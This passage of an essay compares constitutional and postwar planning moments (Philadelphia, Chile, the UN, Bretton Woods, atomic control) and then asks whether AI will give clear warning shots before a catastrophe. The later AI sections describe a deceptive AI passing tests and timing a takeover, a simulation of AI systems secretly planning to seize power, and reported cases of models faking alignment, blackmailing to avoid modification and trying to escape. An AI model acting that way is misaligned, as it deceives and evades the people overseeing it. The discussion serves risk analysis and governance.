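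The opportunity came from a political crisis, not from Madison's studies. The national government was nearly bankrupt, and an uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts had frightened many of the people who later supported the Constitution. Ackerman notes that 55 men attended the convention and 39 signed, and that almost all of them had formed ties across the continent during the Revolutionary War. Many were much more committed to a national government than the average citizen. Without Madison, they might well have written another nationalist plan, perhaps a less coherent one, but nobody knows how different it would have been.

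Ratification was close. Virginia approved the Constitution by 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. In several states, supporters won over doubters by promising to consider amendments, which led to the Bill of Rights. Madison had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, but he succeeded by adapting to what other people wanted, introducing one in the first Congress and steering it through.

### Chile, 2019 to 2023

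In October 2019 a small rise in metro fares in Santiago set off enormous protests about inequality and the cost of living. Within a month, most of Chile's main parties had agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution, which dated from the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. A year later, 78 per cent of voters voted to replace it.

When the chance to replace Chile's constitution came in 2019, the country already had a complete draft of a new one, prepared with some public participation. Around 200,000 people had joined local meetings about a new constitution in 2016, under President Michelle Bachelet, and she sent the draft to Congress in March 2018, days before leaving office. Her successor's government set it aside, and the parties later agreed that a new assembly would begin with a blank page.

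Voters elected 155 members to that assembly, half of them women, with 17 seats reserved for indigenous peoples. Many members were independents. The right won less than a third of the seats, too few to block proposals alone because the assembly required a two-thirds majority. The draft had 388 articles, on subjects ranging from indigenous justice systems to the rights of nature. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

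For the second attempt, Congress appointed 24 experts from across the political spectrum to write a first draft, and they agreed on a text with little dissent. But voters had meanwhile elected a council dominated by the right, which rewrote much of the text to fit its own views. In December 2023, 56 per cent of voters rejected this version. Pinochet's constitution, which earlier governments had heavily amended, stayed in force.

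Chile's experience suggests that having a good draft ready is not what matters most. Bachelet's draft went unused, and the experts' draft went to people who were free to replace its most delicate compromises. In both attempts, a majority of the drafters wrote something that a majority of voters disliked. A change in the electorate made this more likely. Only about 43 per cent of eligible voters voted in the election for the first assembly, when voting was voluntary. Voting was compulsory in the 2022 referendum, and turnout was about 86 per cent, so millions of people who voted on the draft had not helped choose the people who wrote it.

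The first Chilean process was also more inclusive than Philadelphia's in almost every way. This suggests that including many groups in an assembly is different from getting their agreement. It doesn't contradict Elkins and his colleagues, whose data show how long constitutions last after adoption. The Philadelphia delegates had advantages, some of which no democracy should want to copy. They met in secret, chose their own ratification rule and needed approval from an electorate made up mostly of white men with property.

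### Is AI a constitutional moment?

The political philosopher Danielle Allen leads a research network at Harvard whose launch notice describes AI and decentralised technologies as innovations that "have brought us to a constitutional moment in society" (Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*). *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (Allen, Frankel and colleagues, 2023) defines a constitutional moment as one that transforms at least one of political institutions, civil society, the economy, the state, or common understandings of these things.

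Allen and colleagues give the example of social media. The American founders expected distance to moderate politics, because people with extreme views would be scattered across a large country and have to work through elected representatives. Social media lets these people find one another directly, so representation now moderates politics less than the founders intended. Allen and colleagues also say that the global institutions founded after the world wars would have been unthinkable without air travel.

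Some longtermist writers make a more urgent version of the claim about AI, which they think could change society so fast that leaving the rules alone would itself be a radical choice. Suppose a law requires an official to approve every request for surveillance. If AI systems start producing ten thousand well-argued requests a day, the official will approve most of them unread. The law would then no longer protect anyone even though its wording hadn't changed, which is a fast form of institutional drift. These writers regret the hurry, much as Elster would, and mainly want society to come through it with power still widely spread and time to think about the larger questions later.

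None of this meets Ackerman's test. Allen and colleagues cite him for popularising the phrase but define it more broadly, so that a technology can cause a constitutional moment even if no formal higher lawmaking follows. In Ackerman's theory, a technology could at most provide the occasion for one. Allen's own view of AI is less certain than the one in the launch notice. When Gultasli asked her in *Prof. Allen* whether generative AI was a genuinely new constitutional moment, she said, "I don't think I really have an answer." She sees it partly as a continuation of earlier changes in media, though she thinks its speed and scale are new.

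The looser usage is reasonable if it means that AI may force people to renegotiate basic rules, but misleading if it suggests that whoever writes the new rules has the public's authority to do so. To pass Ackerman's test, a movement would have to campaign on a fundamental change in how the country governs AI, win, overcome the institutions that resisted, and keep winning until its opponents accepted the result. Ackerman thinks this takes a decade or two, which is longer than many people who call AI a constitutional moment expect to have.

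## Did wartime planning shape the international institutions founded in the 1940s?

The international institutions of the 1940s came mostly from small groups of officials, unlike Ackerman's constitutional movements, which have to win over voters for a decade or more. The officials began drafting in the middle of the Second World War because they expected an opportunity for change when it ended. Their work is probably the best-documented attempt to prepare for such an opportunity. They left minutes, memos and successive drafts, so historians can compare what they prepared with what governments adopted.

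### From the State Department to the UN Charter

The planning started more than two years before the United States entered the war. On 12 September 1939, eleven days after Germany invaded Poland, two men from the Council on Foreign Relations, a private body in New York, went to the State Department to offer help. That same month, Secretary of State Cordell Hull assigned postwar planning to his assistant Leo Pasvolsky, a Russian-born economist.

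*Instrumental Internationalism* (Wertheim 2019) shows from the minutes that most of the early plans were obsolete within months. In January 1940 the State Department's first planning committee agreed that the United States probably couldn't join anything like the League of Nations. It hoped for a conference of neutral countries instead, and disbanded when Germany overran western Europe that May. The Council's planners then expected the United States to hold only a "quarter-sphere" reaching to the middle of Brazil. By the autumn Britain had survived, and they were planning for American military dominance almost everywhere outside Nazi Europe.

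In 1941 the planners and President Roosevelt wanted the United States and Britain to police the world together. When Roosevelt and Churchill wrote the Atlantic Charter that August, Roosevelt struck out a reference to an "effective international organization". But the planners came to fear that the American public would reject an Anglo-American police force as imperialism. A new State Department committee, which first met in February 1942, decided within weeks that the United States should found a world organisation before the war ended, while the opportunity lasted. Under Secretary of State Sumner Welles, who led the discussions, warned that delay "might give American opinion time to veer away".

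On 28 March 1942 the planners sketched what became the Security Council. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China or France would make the decisions. Four or five smaller states would take turns in the other seats, without the veto that every member of the League's council had. Welles called this "a sop for the smaller states". That summer the planners dropped the League's rule that members must impose sanctions on an aggressor, which left the great powers free to decide case by case.

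Roosevelt accepted the idea only in early 1943. Welles left the government later that year, and Pasvolsky took charge of the drafting. His papers from August 1943, listed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Conferences at Washington and Quebec, 1943*, include a draft declaration for the four main Allies. In Moscow that autumn, the four governments publicly committed to a general international organisation.

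Their delegates met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944. Their proposals were the working text for the San Francisco conference, where fifty states adopted the Charter in June 1945 (United Nations lawyers have published a chronology of these steps). The Charter kept much of the 1942 outline: a small council with permanent seats for the great powers, an assembly of all members, and no automatic sanctions.

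The veto took longest to settle. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Soviet Union insisted at Dumbarton Oaks that a great power should be able to veto action even in a dispute it was part of. At Yalta in February 1945, the leaders agreed on a compromise under which a permanent member would have to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes but could veto any use of force or sanctions, including against itself.

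Smaller states tried to restrict the veto further and to give the General Assembly more power, but they mostly failed, according to the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference*. Australia's experience shows that preparation can partly make up for weakness. Its foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, brought a delegation that had studied and rehearsed every detail of the Dumbarton Oaks text (*Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*). The Australians won a pledge to promote full employment, to which no great power strongly objected. Their amendment to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes lost by 20 votes to 10. During the debate an American delegate, Senator Tom Connally, tore up a copy of the draft to show what the smaller states would do to the Charter if they insisted.

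The Charter allowed its members to hold a review conference after ten years. Time's *From Where to Where* pointed out in 1945 that every big power would still have to accept any amendment, so change could be as difficult in 1955 as it already was. No such conference has met. Members have amended the Charter only three times, to enlarge two of its councils and adjust the voting majorities to match.

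### Keynes, White and Bretton Woods

The monetary planners wanted to prevent a repeat of the 1930s, when countries that imported more than they exported ran short of foreign currency. Their governments responded with devaluations and trade barriers that made their neighbours poorer. The British and American treasuries each had a plan for lending to countries that ran short of foreign currency.

The economist John Maynard Keynes drafted the British plan in 1941, after a government ministry asked him to answer German propaganda about a "New Order" for Europe. As LSE (2023) describes it, central banks would hold accounts at an International Clearing Union in a new currency called bancor. If Britain imported £100 million more than it exported, its account would be overdrawn by that amount, and the countries that sold it the goods would receive matching credits. Large overdrafts and credits would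 both incur charges, so surplus countries would share the pressure to adjust. Keynes admitted that the plan was "perhaps Utopian", because it assumed more trust between countries than was safe.

Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury sent his outline to Secretary Henry Morgenthau on 30 December 1941, three weeks after Pearl Harbor. Under the plan, members would pay gold and their own currencies into a fund and borrow one another's currencies from it, while a separate bank would lend for reconstruction. According to a book review published by the IMF, White was convinced that the Allies had to design the system while they were still fighting.

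Raymond Mikesell, who joined White's staff in 1942, credits Keynes's plan with several technical advantages in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994). Under White's plan, for example, a country with an overall surplus might still be short of one particular currency and have to borrow it. But the Americans objected to the possible cost of Keynes's plan. Keynes suggested overdraft limits equal to three-quarters of each country's prewar trade, or about $38 billion in total, of which the American share would be about $8 billion. If every other country used its whole overdraft and the United States was the only creditor, it would have to supply the other $30 billion. Critics called this scenario unrealistic, since other countries would have surpluses too, but White's team was sure that Congress would never accept it.

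The two sides negotiated through 1943 and published a Joint Statement in April 1944. By the time 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, that July, they had little left to decide about the Fund's basic design. Mikesell recalls that the American, British and Canadian delegates quickly rejected most motions that contradicted the Joint Statement.

| Early provision | Whose | What happened to it |
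| --- | --- | --- |
| A fund of gold and national currencies | White | Kept |
| Fund approval for changes in exchange rates | White | Kept, with some freedom for small changes |
| Fund power to reject members' monetary and price policies | White | Dropped |
| A duty on members to reduce trade barriers | White | Dropped |
| Bank finance for food relief and a raw materials corporation | White | Dropped |
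| Bancor and automatic overdrafts | Keynes | Rejected |
| Charges on countries with large surpluses | Keynes | Rejected |
| A transition period before countries lift currency controls | Keynes | Kept |

Boughton (2024) concludes in *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* that the Bretton Woods conference adopted essentially White's plan, though in a much reduced form. Most of the cuts came from other American agencies and White's own staff. His 1942 draft had covered work that belonged to many other agencies, and he readily gave up those parts to win agreement on the rest.

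One episode shows how little a technical document may have to do with a decision. In April 1943 White asked Mikesell for a formula to set each country's quota, which determined its contribution, borrowing rights and votes. White already knew what he wanted the answer to be. The United States should get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half of that, the Soviet Union a little less than Britain, and China somewhat less again, a ranking that Roosevelt had approved. After four days and dozens of trials, Mikesell had

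quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

where Y is national income, R is gold and dollar reserves, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. He admits to having taken some liberties with the income estimates. Even so, he couldn't get France below China, so the Treasury later raised China's figure by hand.

The institutions have lasted much better than the plan. The system of fixed exchange rates ended in 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Mikesell thinks the Fund was largely irrelevant for its first fifteen years, and that the present work of the Fund and the Bank bears little resemblance to what the delegates intended. The planners also misjudged the postwar world. According to PBS's *Would a New Bretton Woods Save the Global Economy?*, White and Morgenthau assumed, among other things, that the Soviet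 Union would remain an ally, that Germany could be safely deindustrialised, and that short-term loans would be enough to restart trade. The United States abandoned all three assumptions with the Marshall Plan of 1947, a huge programme of aid to Europe. The planners left behind two organisations with money, staff and fairly flexible charters, and later governments used them for other purposes.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

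White's 1942 draft would even have required the Bank's members to sign a "magna carta of the United Nations" on human rights. That requirement was also dropped, and human rights were nearly left out of the UN Charter. At Dumbarton Oaks the American lawyer Benjamin Cohen suggested a paragraph, preserved by the US State Department, that would have made each state responsible for respecting its people's rights. The published proposals mentioned human rights only in passing. *Making a Difference*, the American Jewish Committee's account of its own lobbying, says word leaked that the British and Soviet delegations had refused anything more.

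The Committee's leaders took the matter to Roosevelt in March 1945. The final Charter required the UN to set up a commission to promote human rights. The Committee was not solely responsible for this, since other American groups and several Latin American governments also pressed for stronger language at San Francisco.

That commission began work in January 1947, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's widow. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer on the UN staff, wrote a first draft of 48 articles in a few weeks. He could work that quickly because he borrowed from earlier texts, including national constitutions and a statement of essential rights that a committee of the American Law Institute had finished in 1944. Panama had tried and failed to get that statement into the Charter at San Francisco, but two years later it was one of Humphrey's main models.

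The French jurist René Cassin reorganised Humphrey's text, and delegates argued over it until the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. The rights to work, education and social security survived from Humphrey's draft, alongside the older civil liberties. Delegates removed an individual's right to petition the UN and an article protecting minorities. They reduced a right to resist tyranny to a remark in the preamble. An Australian proposal for an international court of human rights failed. The Declaration was not binding, and governments adopted the treaties meant to give it legal force only in 1966.

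The Universal Declaration of Human Rights lacked enforcement because the great powers opposed it. The United States had racial segregation and the Soviet Union had labour camps, so neither government wanted foreigners judging its conduct. Great-power influence explains much less of the content of the thirty articles. Because the text would not be binding, the great powers had less reason to fight over every clause, and delegates from Chile, Lebanon, China and India could influence it a good deal.

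### The plan to control atomic energy

The atomic bomb surprised nearly everyone planning the postwar order. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb before the war ended, but they chose to keep it secret. Serious work on international control began only after Hiroshima. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which in turn appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's main scientific guide.

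The Acheson-Lilienthal report, completed in March 1946 after about ten weeks, argued that a ban enforced by inspection would fail because a country could run uranium plants for electricity and divert some of the material to bombs. Inspectors would have to watch every legitimate plant and guess at its owner's intentions. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving only the safer work to individual countries. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors who found one wouldn't need to determine its purpose. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized those on its territory would alert the others and wouldn't gain a monopoly.

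President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN. Baruch thought the plan useless without punishment for violators, so he added penalties and insisted that no country could veto them. Acheson thought this would only make a Soviet refusal certain. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the text said about penalties.

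Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss inspection. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would keep their bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own programme. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

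Baruch's changes can't have helped, but Stalin seems unlikely to have handed his uranium to an international authority even without them. The original report also left the United States with its bombs during the transition, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb.

The other plans required much less of the Soviet Union. The UN needed Soviet membership, so its founders offered a veto in return. The Fund could open without the Soviet Union, as it did after Stalin declined to join. The Soviet bloc could abstain on the Universal Declaration without stopping it. Only the atomic plan needed full Soviet cooperation and also required Stalin to give up both a weapon and the veto he had just won. When governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they gave it neither ownership of nuclear plants nor the power to punish. It inspects national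 facilities and can report violations to the Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues explain, but the veto still applies there.

### Was it simply American power?

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build rules that bind everybody, including itself. He argues that rules can be the best choice because the winner's advantage won't last. For example, if the winner could extract 10 units a year by pressure for ten years, but only 3 a year after its rivals recovered, it would get 160 over thirty years. Rules that brought it 7 units every year would be worth 210. The weaker states may agree because the rules protect them from the winner when they are least able to protect themselves.

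Wertheim objects that this makes the United States sound like a reluctant superpower. In his account, the planners wanted military supremacy first and accepted a world organisation only after removing the League's most binding duties. His account fits the Charter better than Ikenberry's does, since the American veto means the Council can't order the United States to do anything. Ikenberry's theory fits the Fund somewhat better. The dollar's link to gold did constrain American policy, although the United States ended the link once it became too costly.

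A stronger claim is that American power decided the results of the 1940s and planning only filled in the details. Much of the evidence supports this. Keynes's plan was at least as well prepared as White's, but it lost. Britain could not insist on it because it would need an American loan as soon as the war ended. Evatt was as well prepared as anyone at San Francisco, but he lost on the veto. The IMF's quotas came from a ranking that Roosevelt had approved before anyone wrote a formula.

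But power doesn't explain which American plan the United States backed. Roosevelt was just as powerful in early 1942, when he wanted three or four countries to run the world without any universal body. Welles spent months trying to persuade him otherwise. Wertheim thinks Welles's detailed plan may have convinced him, though he notes that Roosevelt was also growing more suspicious of Soviet intentions by then. When an American cabinet committee met in May 1942 to discuss postwar finance, White's was the only plan it had. Economists elsewhere in the government preferred larger gold contributions or more flexible exchange rates, but they ended up amending his draft. In *Why White, Not Keynes?*, Boughton (2002) likewise attributes the result partly to White's own views, since he was more committed than Keynes to a multilateral system.

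So planning seems to have mattered most inside the strongest government, before the negotiations with other countries began. How much it mattered is uncertain, as with Madison's plan in Philadelphia. If White had not written his plan, another Treasury official might have proposed a fund much like his.

The failure of the International Trade Organization suggests that timing also mattered. The State Department planned it during the war too, but the negotiations took much longer, and governments signed its charter in Havana only in March 1948. Congress had approved the Bretton Woods agreements in July 1945, but it never approved the Havana charter, and Truman gave up on it in 1950. The United States was no less powerful by then, and the charter was well prepared. Business groups disliked its many exceptions, so the delay was not the only problem, but the history fits Welles's fear that American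 enthusiasm would fade.

### Planning without years of notice

The wartime planners had advantages that most people preparing for a high-plasticity moment will lack. They knew the war would end, and after 1942 they could be fairly confident about who would win. Almost six years passed between the first visit to the State Department and the signing of the UN Charter, so they had time to discard several bad plans. They worked for a government that would certainly take part in the negotiations and could decide when to hold the conferences. Germany and Japan had no say, and many of the European delegations at Bretton Woods represented governments in exile with little authority.

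The atomic plan is a closer model for an opportunity that arrives by surprise. A small group of capable people produced a detailed and original proposal in ten weeks, but that was too little time to find out what the Soviet Union would accept. White and Keynes had argued for more than a year before Bretton Woods, and the four main Allies had spent seven weeks at Dumbarton Oaks before anyone else saw a draft. Gromyko, by contrast, heard Baruch's terms at the same time as reporters did. Earlier talks might have failed too, given what Stalin wanted, but the Americans would at least have learned this before committing themselves in public.

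## Will AI give clear warnings before a catastrophe, and would they be heeded?

Unlike the wartime planners, people who worry about advanced AI can't count on a known event to create an opportunity for change. Many of them expect a warning shot to create one, with an AI system doing something alarming but survivable and governments then acting. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls this hope a fantasy. For it to come true, a failure has to happen before the catastrophe, and the people who could prevent the catastrophe have to draw the right lesson from that failure.

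### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks there will be no usable signal. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke, the student reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same.

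Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. People still leave the building because they know everyone else has heard the alarm and nobody will think them foolish. In Granovetter's terms, an alarm lets people with high thresholds leave without waiting for one another to go first.

Yudkowsky expects signs of danger from AI but never a clear warning. One reason is that even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Another reason is that people can explain away each achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also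 that chess was easier for machines than it had seemed.

At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that artificial general intelligence was far off. Yudkowsky then asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered. He concludes that experts won't announce the danger in time because they have no model they could use to judge when to do so. In a passage from his essay quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, he says people can either act without a clear signal or wait until it is too late to help much.

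One reader replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, a group could choose a milestone in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise its response. The essay is also mainly about how close powerful AI is, while a warning shot is supposed to show that it is dangerous. Someone could be sure that powerful AI will arrive next year and still look forward to it.

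In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that an AI would show clear signs of danger before a catastrophe. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Its developers would test it in isolation, see excellent results and release it.

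Good test results are informative only if a dangerous system would have done worse. Suppose a dangerous system gives itself away in 1 per cent of tests. Its chance of passing 500 independent tests is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. But if the system can recognise tests and never gives itself away during one, it would pass all 500, as a safe system would, and the developers would learn nothing. Much of the disagreement about warning shots is therefore about how competent the first deceptive systems will be.

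### Why smaller failures might come first

Bostrom's scenario is easiest to imagine with a single system that improves quickly and has time to wait. AI development has since differed from this picture in several ways, and some researchers now think partial failures are more likely than they once seemed.

- **Uneven capabilities.** A system may be superb at programming and poor at judging people. It could overestimate its chances, attempt something it can't finish and get caught.
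- **Frequent replacement.** Developers retrain and retire models every few months. A model that expects a successor with different goals has a reason to act early, although it might also wait if it thought it could influence the successor's goals.
- **Slower progress.** If capabilities improve in steps with pauses between them, there is more time in which systems are able to cause harm but unable to take over.

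A simple simulation posted online by an amateur critic of AI doom scenarios shows how overconfidence could bring the first takeover attempt forward. In it, 1,000 AI systems all secretly plan to seize power. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of success, but none knows this. Their estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after a little under four years, so its attack will probably fail and alert everyone to the others.

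The chance that nobody has attacked by year t is

P = [1 − F(t)]^n

where n is the number of systems and F(t) is the share of estimates below t. With 1,000 systems, it is practically certain that one will attack before year six. With three systems, the chance that all of them wait the full ten years is 0.5^3, or one in eight.

The calculation depends heavily on the estimates being independent. A thousand copies of the same model would probably all make the same mistake or all avoid it, so they might count as one system. Most people also use AI from only a few companies, which train their models by similar methods. The simulation's creator acknowledges that a very early attack might be so feeble that it reassured people. He thinks this would matter only if attacks were rare, because a series of steadily stronger ones would be hard to ignore.

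Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the pessimistic view in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that there may be some warning shots, but expect them to come from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything. They argue that a superintelligence wouldn't act so clumsily that people had time to stop it. But a disaster caused by a weaker system may teach the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people and that society urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

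The supplement adds that danger may not grow in proportion to ability. Primates a tenth of the way to being human didn't get a tenth of the way to the moon, and similarly, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence may do nothing that looks like a tenth of a catastrophe.

People's estimates of the chance of a warning shot differ partly because they define the term differently. One MIRI employee put the chance at 12 per cent and said his colleagues would give completely different numbers. Another AI researcher expected many AI systems to embezzle money, threaten their users and cover up their failures. When someone suggested that an event should count as a warning shot only if it changes the minds of half of current sceptics, he pointed out that by this standard even COVID-19 probably wasn't a warning shot about the worst pandemics.

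### Is a warning shot something people can observe?

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that this confusion goes beyond definitions, because calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. So whoever sees one must decide whether it was a sign of something worse or a minor fault that the developer can easily fix. A person who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot is in effect promising only to do so once something convinces them.

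Gwern's example is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so many people found them funny, as they might if a small child coldly threatened to kill them. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and people set Sydney's words to music and shared jokes about it. Later models that could imitate the persona drew little attention.

Gwern expects any early attempt at deception to look amateurish, because a competent attempt would be a disaster or would go unnoticed. Similarly, investigators of industrial accidents often find a series of earlier faults that now look like obvious warnings, but people got used to them because nothing bad followed. This is called "normalization of deviance", and it fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people who have read about near misses take more risks.

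The record since then gives Gwern some support. In laboratory tests, AI systems have faked agreement with their developers' goals, tried to blackmail people to avoid modification and tried to escape the servers that host them. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes the world's response as a "collective shrug". It also notes the available excuses: the systems misbehaved only sometimes, the situations were contrived, and the systems may have been playing a role. Some of these excuses could well be right, since a test designed to tempt a system into blackmail doesn't show how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

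Even a much larger event can be interpreted in different ways. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* said the attack might be the jolt society needed, but also that society was mostly still not waking up.

People can avoid Gwern's circularity by specifying the event before it happens. A company could say that it will stop training if an outside evaluator finds that a model has copied its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to another server without being told to. People could still argue about whether this had happened, but they couldn't so easily decide afterwards that it didn't matter.

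### What sceptics said would change their minds

In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. It had them discuss the subject and asked which developments by 2030 would change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put that chance at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent.

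The hypothetical development that most separated the two groups was a finding by an evaluation organisation that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A series of increasingly serious AI incidents, ending in 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage, would raise it only to 0.25 per cent.

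Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent makes the odds about ten times higher, so these numbers are less discouraging for anyone relying on warning shots than they look. If two more equally strong and independent pieces of evidence arrived, a sceptic who reasoned the same way would move to about 9 per cent after the first and 51 per cent after the second. Reaching even odds would take about eight developments if each were only as persuasive as the series of incidents.

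It seems odd that a laboratory finding would worry sceptics more than 100,000 deaths would. One reason may be that the damage threshold can be met without any deaths. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused roughly $10 billion in damage, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it.

Another reason is that the forecasts combine how dangerous AI is with how well people respond. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance that society will then fail to prevent it. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A terrible accident might raise the first number to 60 per cent and, by frightening governments into action, lower the second to 25 per cent. Their overall estimate would fall to 15 per cent even though they had become more convinced of the danger.

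The worried group's answers suggest that this happens. Its members said the series of incidents would make them less worried about an existential catastrophe, mostly because they expected society to react. In another of the institute's studies, experts considered a warning in which AI takes power away from administrators, and were not reassured in the same way. The institute suggested that the question's wording might explain the difference, or that the few people who answered it expected a poor response to the warning.

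So we can't infer from the sceptics' small updates how much regulation they would support after a disaster. The answers are also three years old, from a time when AI systems could do far less on their own. They were hypothetical too, and people are often bad at predicting how an event will affect them, especially when they have never experienced anything like it.

### Concern without an accident

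An accident is only one way for people to become concerned enough to act. In 2023 Oliver Guest, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed the term "Risk Awareness Moment" for the point after which the people who matter are concerned enough about extreme AI risks to make extreme countermeasures possible, though not inevitable. He had in mind measures such as very costly national regulation or agreements between rival countries.

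Who needs to be convinced depends on the proposed measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders, while a national law needs people in government and perhaps the public. Guest's definition also doesn't specify what convinces them or how quickly. An AI failure could convince them in a day, or a series of books and speeches could do so over several years.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made big news by accusing the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this within a decade at over 10 per cent. Fortune (2026) called Coxon's message the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. The embarrassment that Yudkowsky described in 2017 has evidently weakened,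 at least among people who build these systems. But the publicity doesn't show that any audience has had a Risk Awareness Moment, because it doesn't show that costly measures have become possible.

Guest's claim is as hard to refute as Kingdon's scheme unless someone measures concern separately, perhaps by surveying legislators about specific proposals before they vote. The definition also includes a point "after which" concern is high, although Downs's cycle suggests that people may soon turn their attention to something else.

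Guest doubted that every audience would have such a moment. Progress might be so fast that the public has no time to change its mind. *Warning shots: risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that political groups may no longer be able to hear the same warning, because their social media feeds show them different realities.

He also gave three reasons why concern might not be enough. Effective measures may be too hard to arrange in the time available. People who learn how powerful AI could become may decide that the benefits, such as much longer lives, are worth the risk. And countries that would all gain from an agreement may be unable to trust one another to keep it.

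### Eight criteria for a useful warning

The 2026 analysis "Warning shots for AI existential risk" tries to judge possible warnings before they happen. It was written by supporters of an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and it counts a warning shot as successful only if the warning leads to effective action against superintelligence. It lists eight criteria and applies the first seven to several kinds of event. It does not apply the eighth, whether a response is ready, because that depends little on the event itself.

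| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes, though defenders may fix weaknesses first |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible afterwards | Doubtful | Probably, since similar attacks already happen |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if essential services stop |
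| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Observers hadn't already allowed for it | Yes | Only if the damage or the AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A policy and well-placed advocates are ready | Not assessed | Not assessed |

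A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but people might never agree that AI was responsible. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with an AI's help might look like any other. An AI company could search its records for the conversations that led to the virus, but it might not have kept them, and if it had, it would have reasons to keep quiet. A careful attacker could split the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that no company monitors.

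Even if everyone knew that AI had helped create the virus, governments might want more AI to design vaccines and detect new outbreaks. They would also be busy caring for the sick while AI development continued, so the pandemic could use up the time left for prevention.

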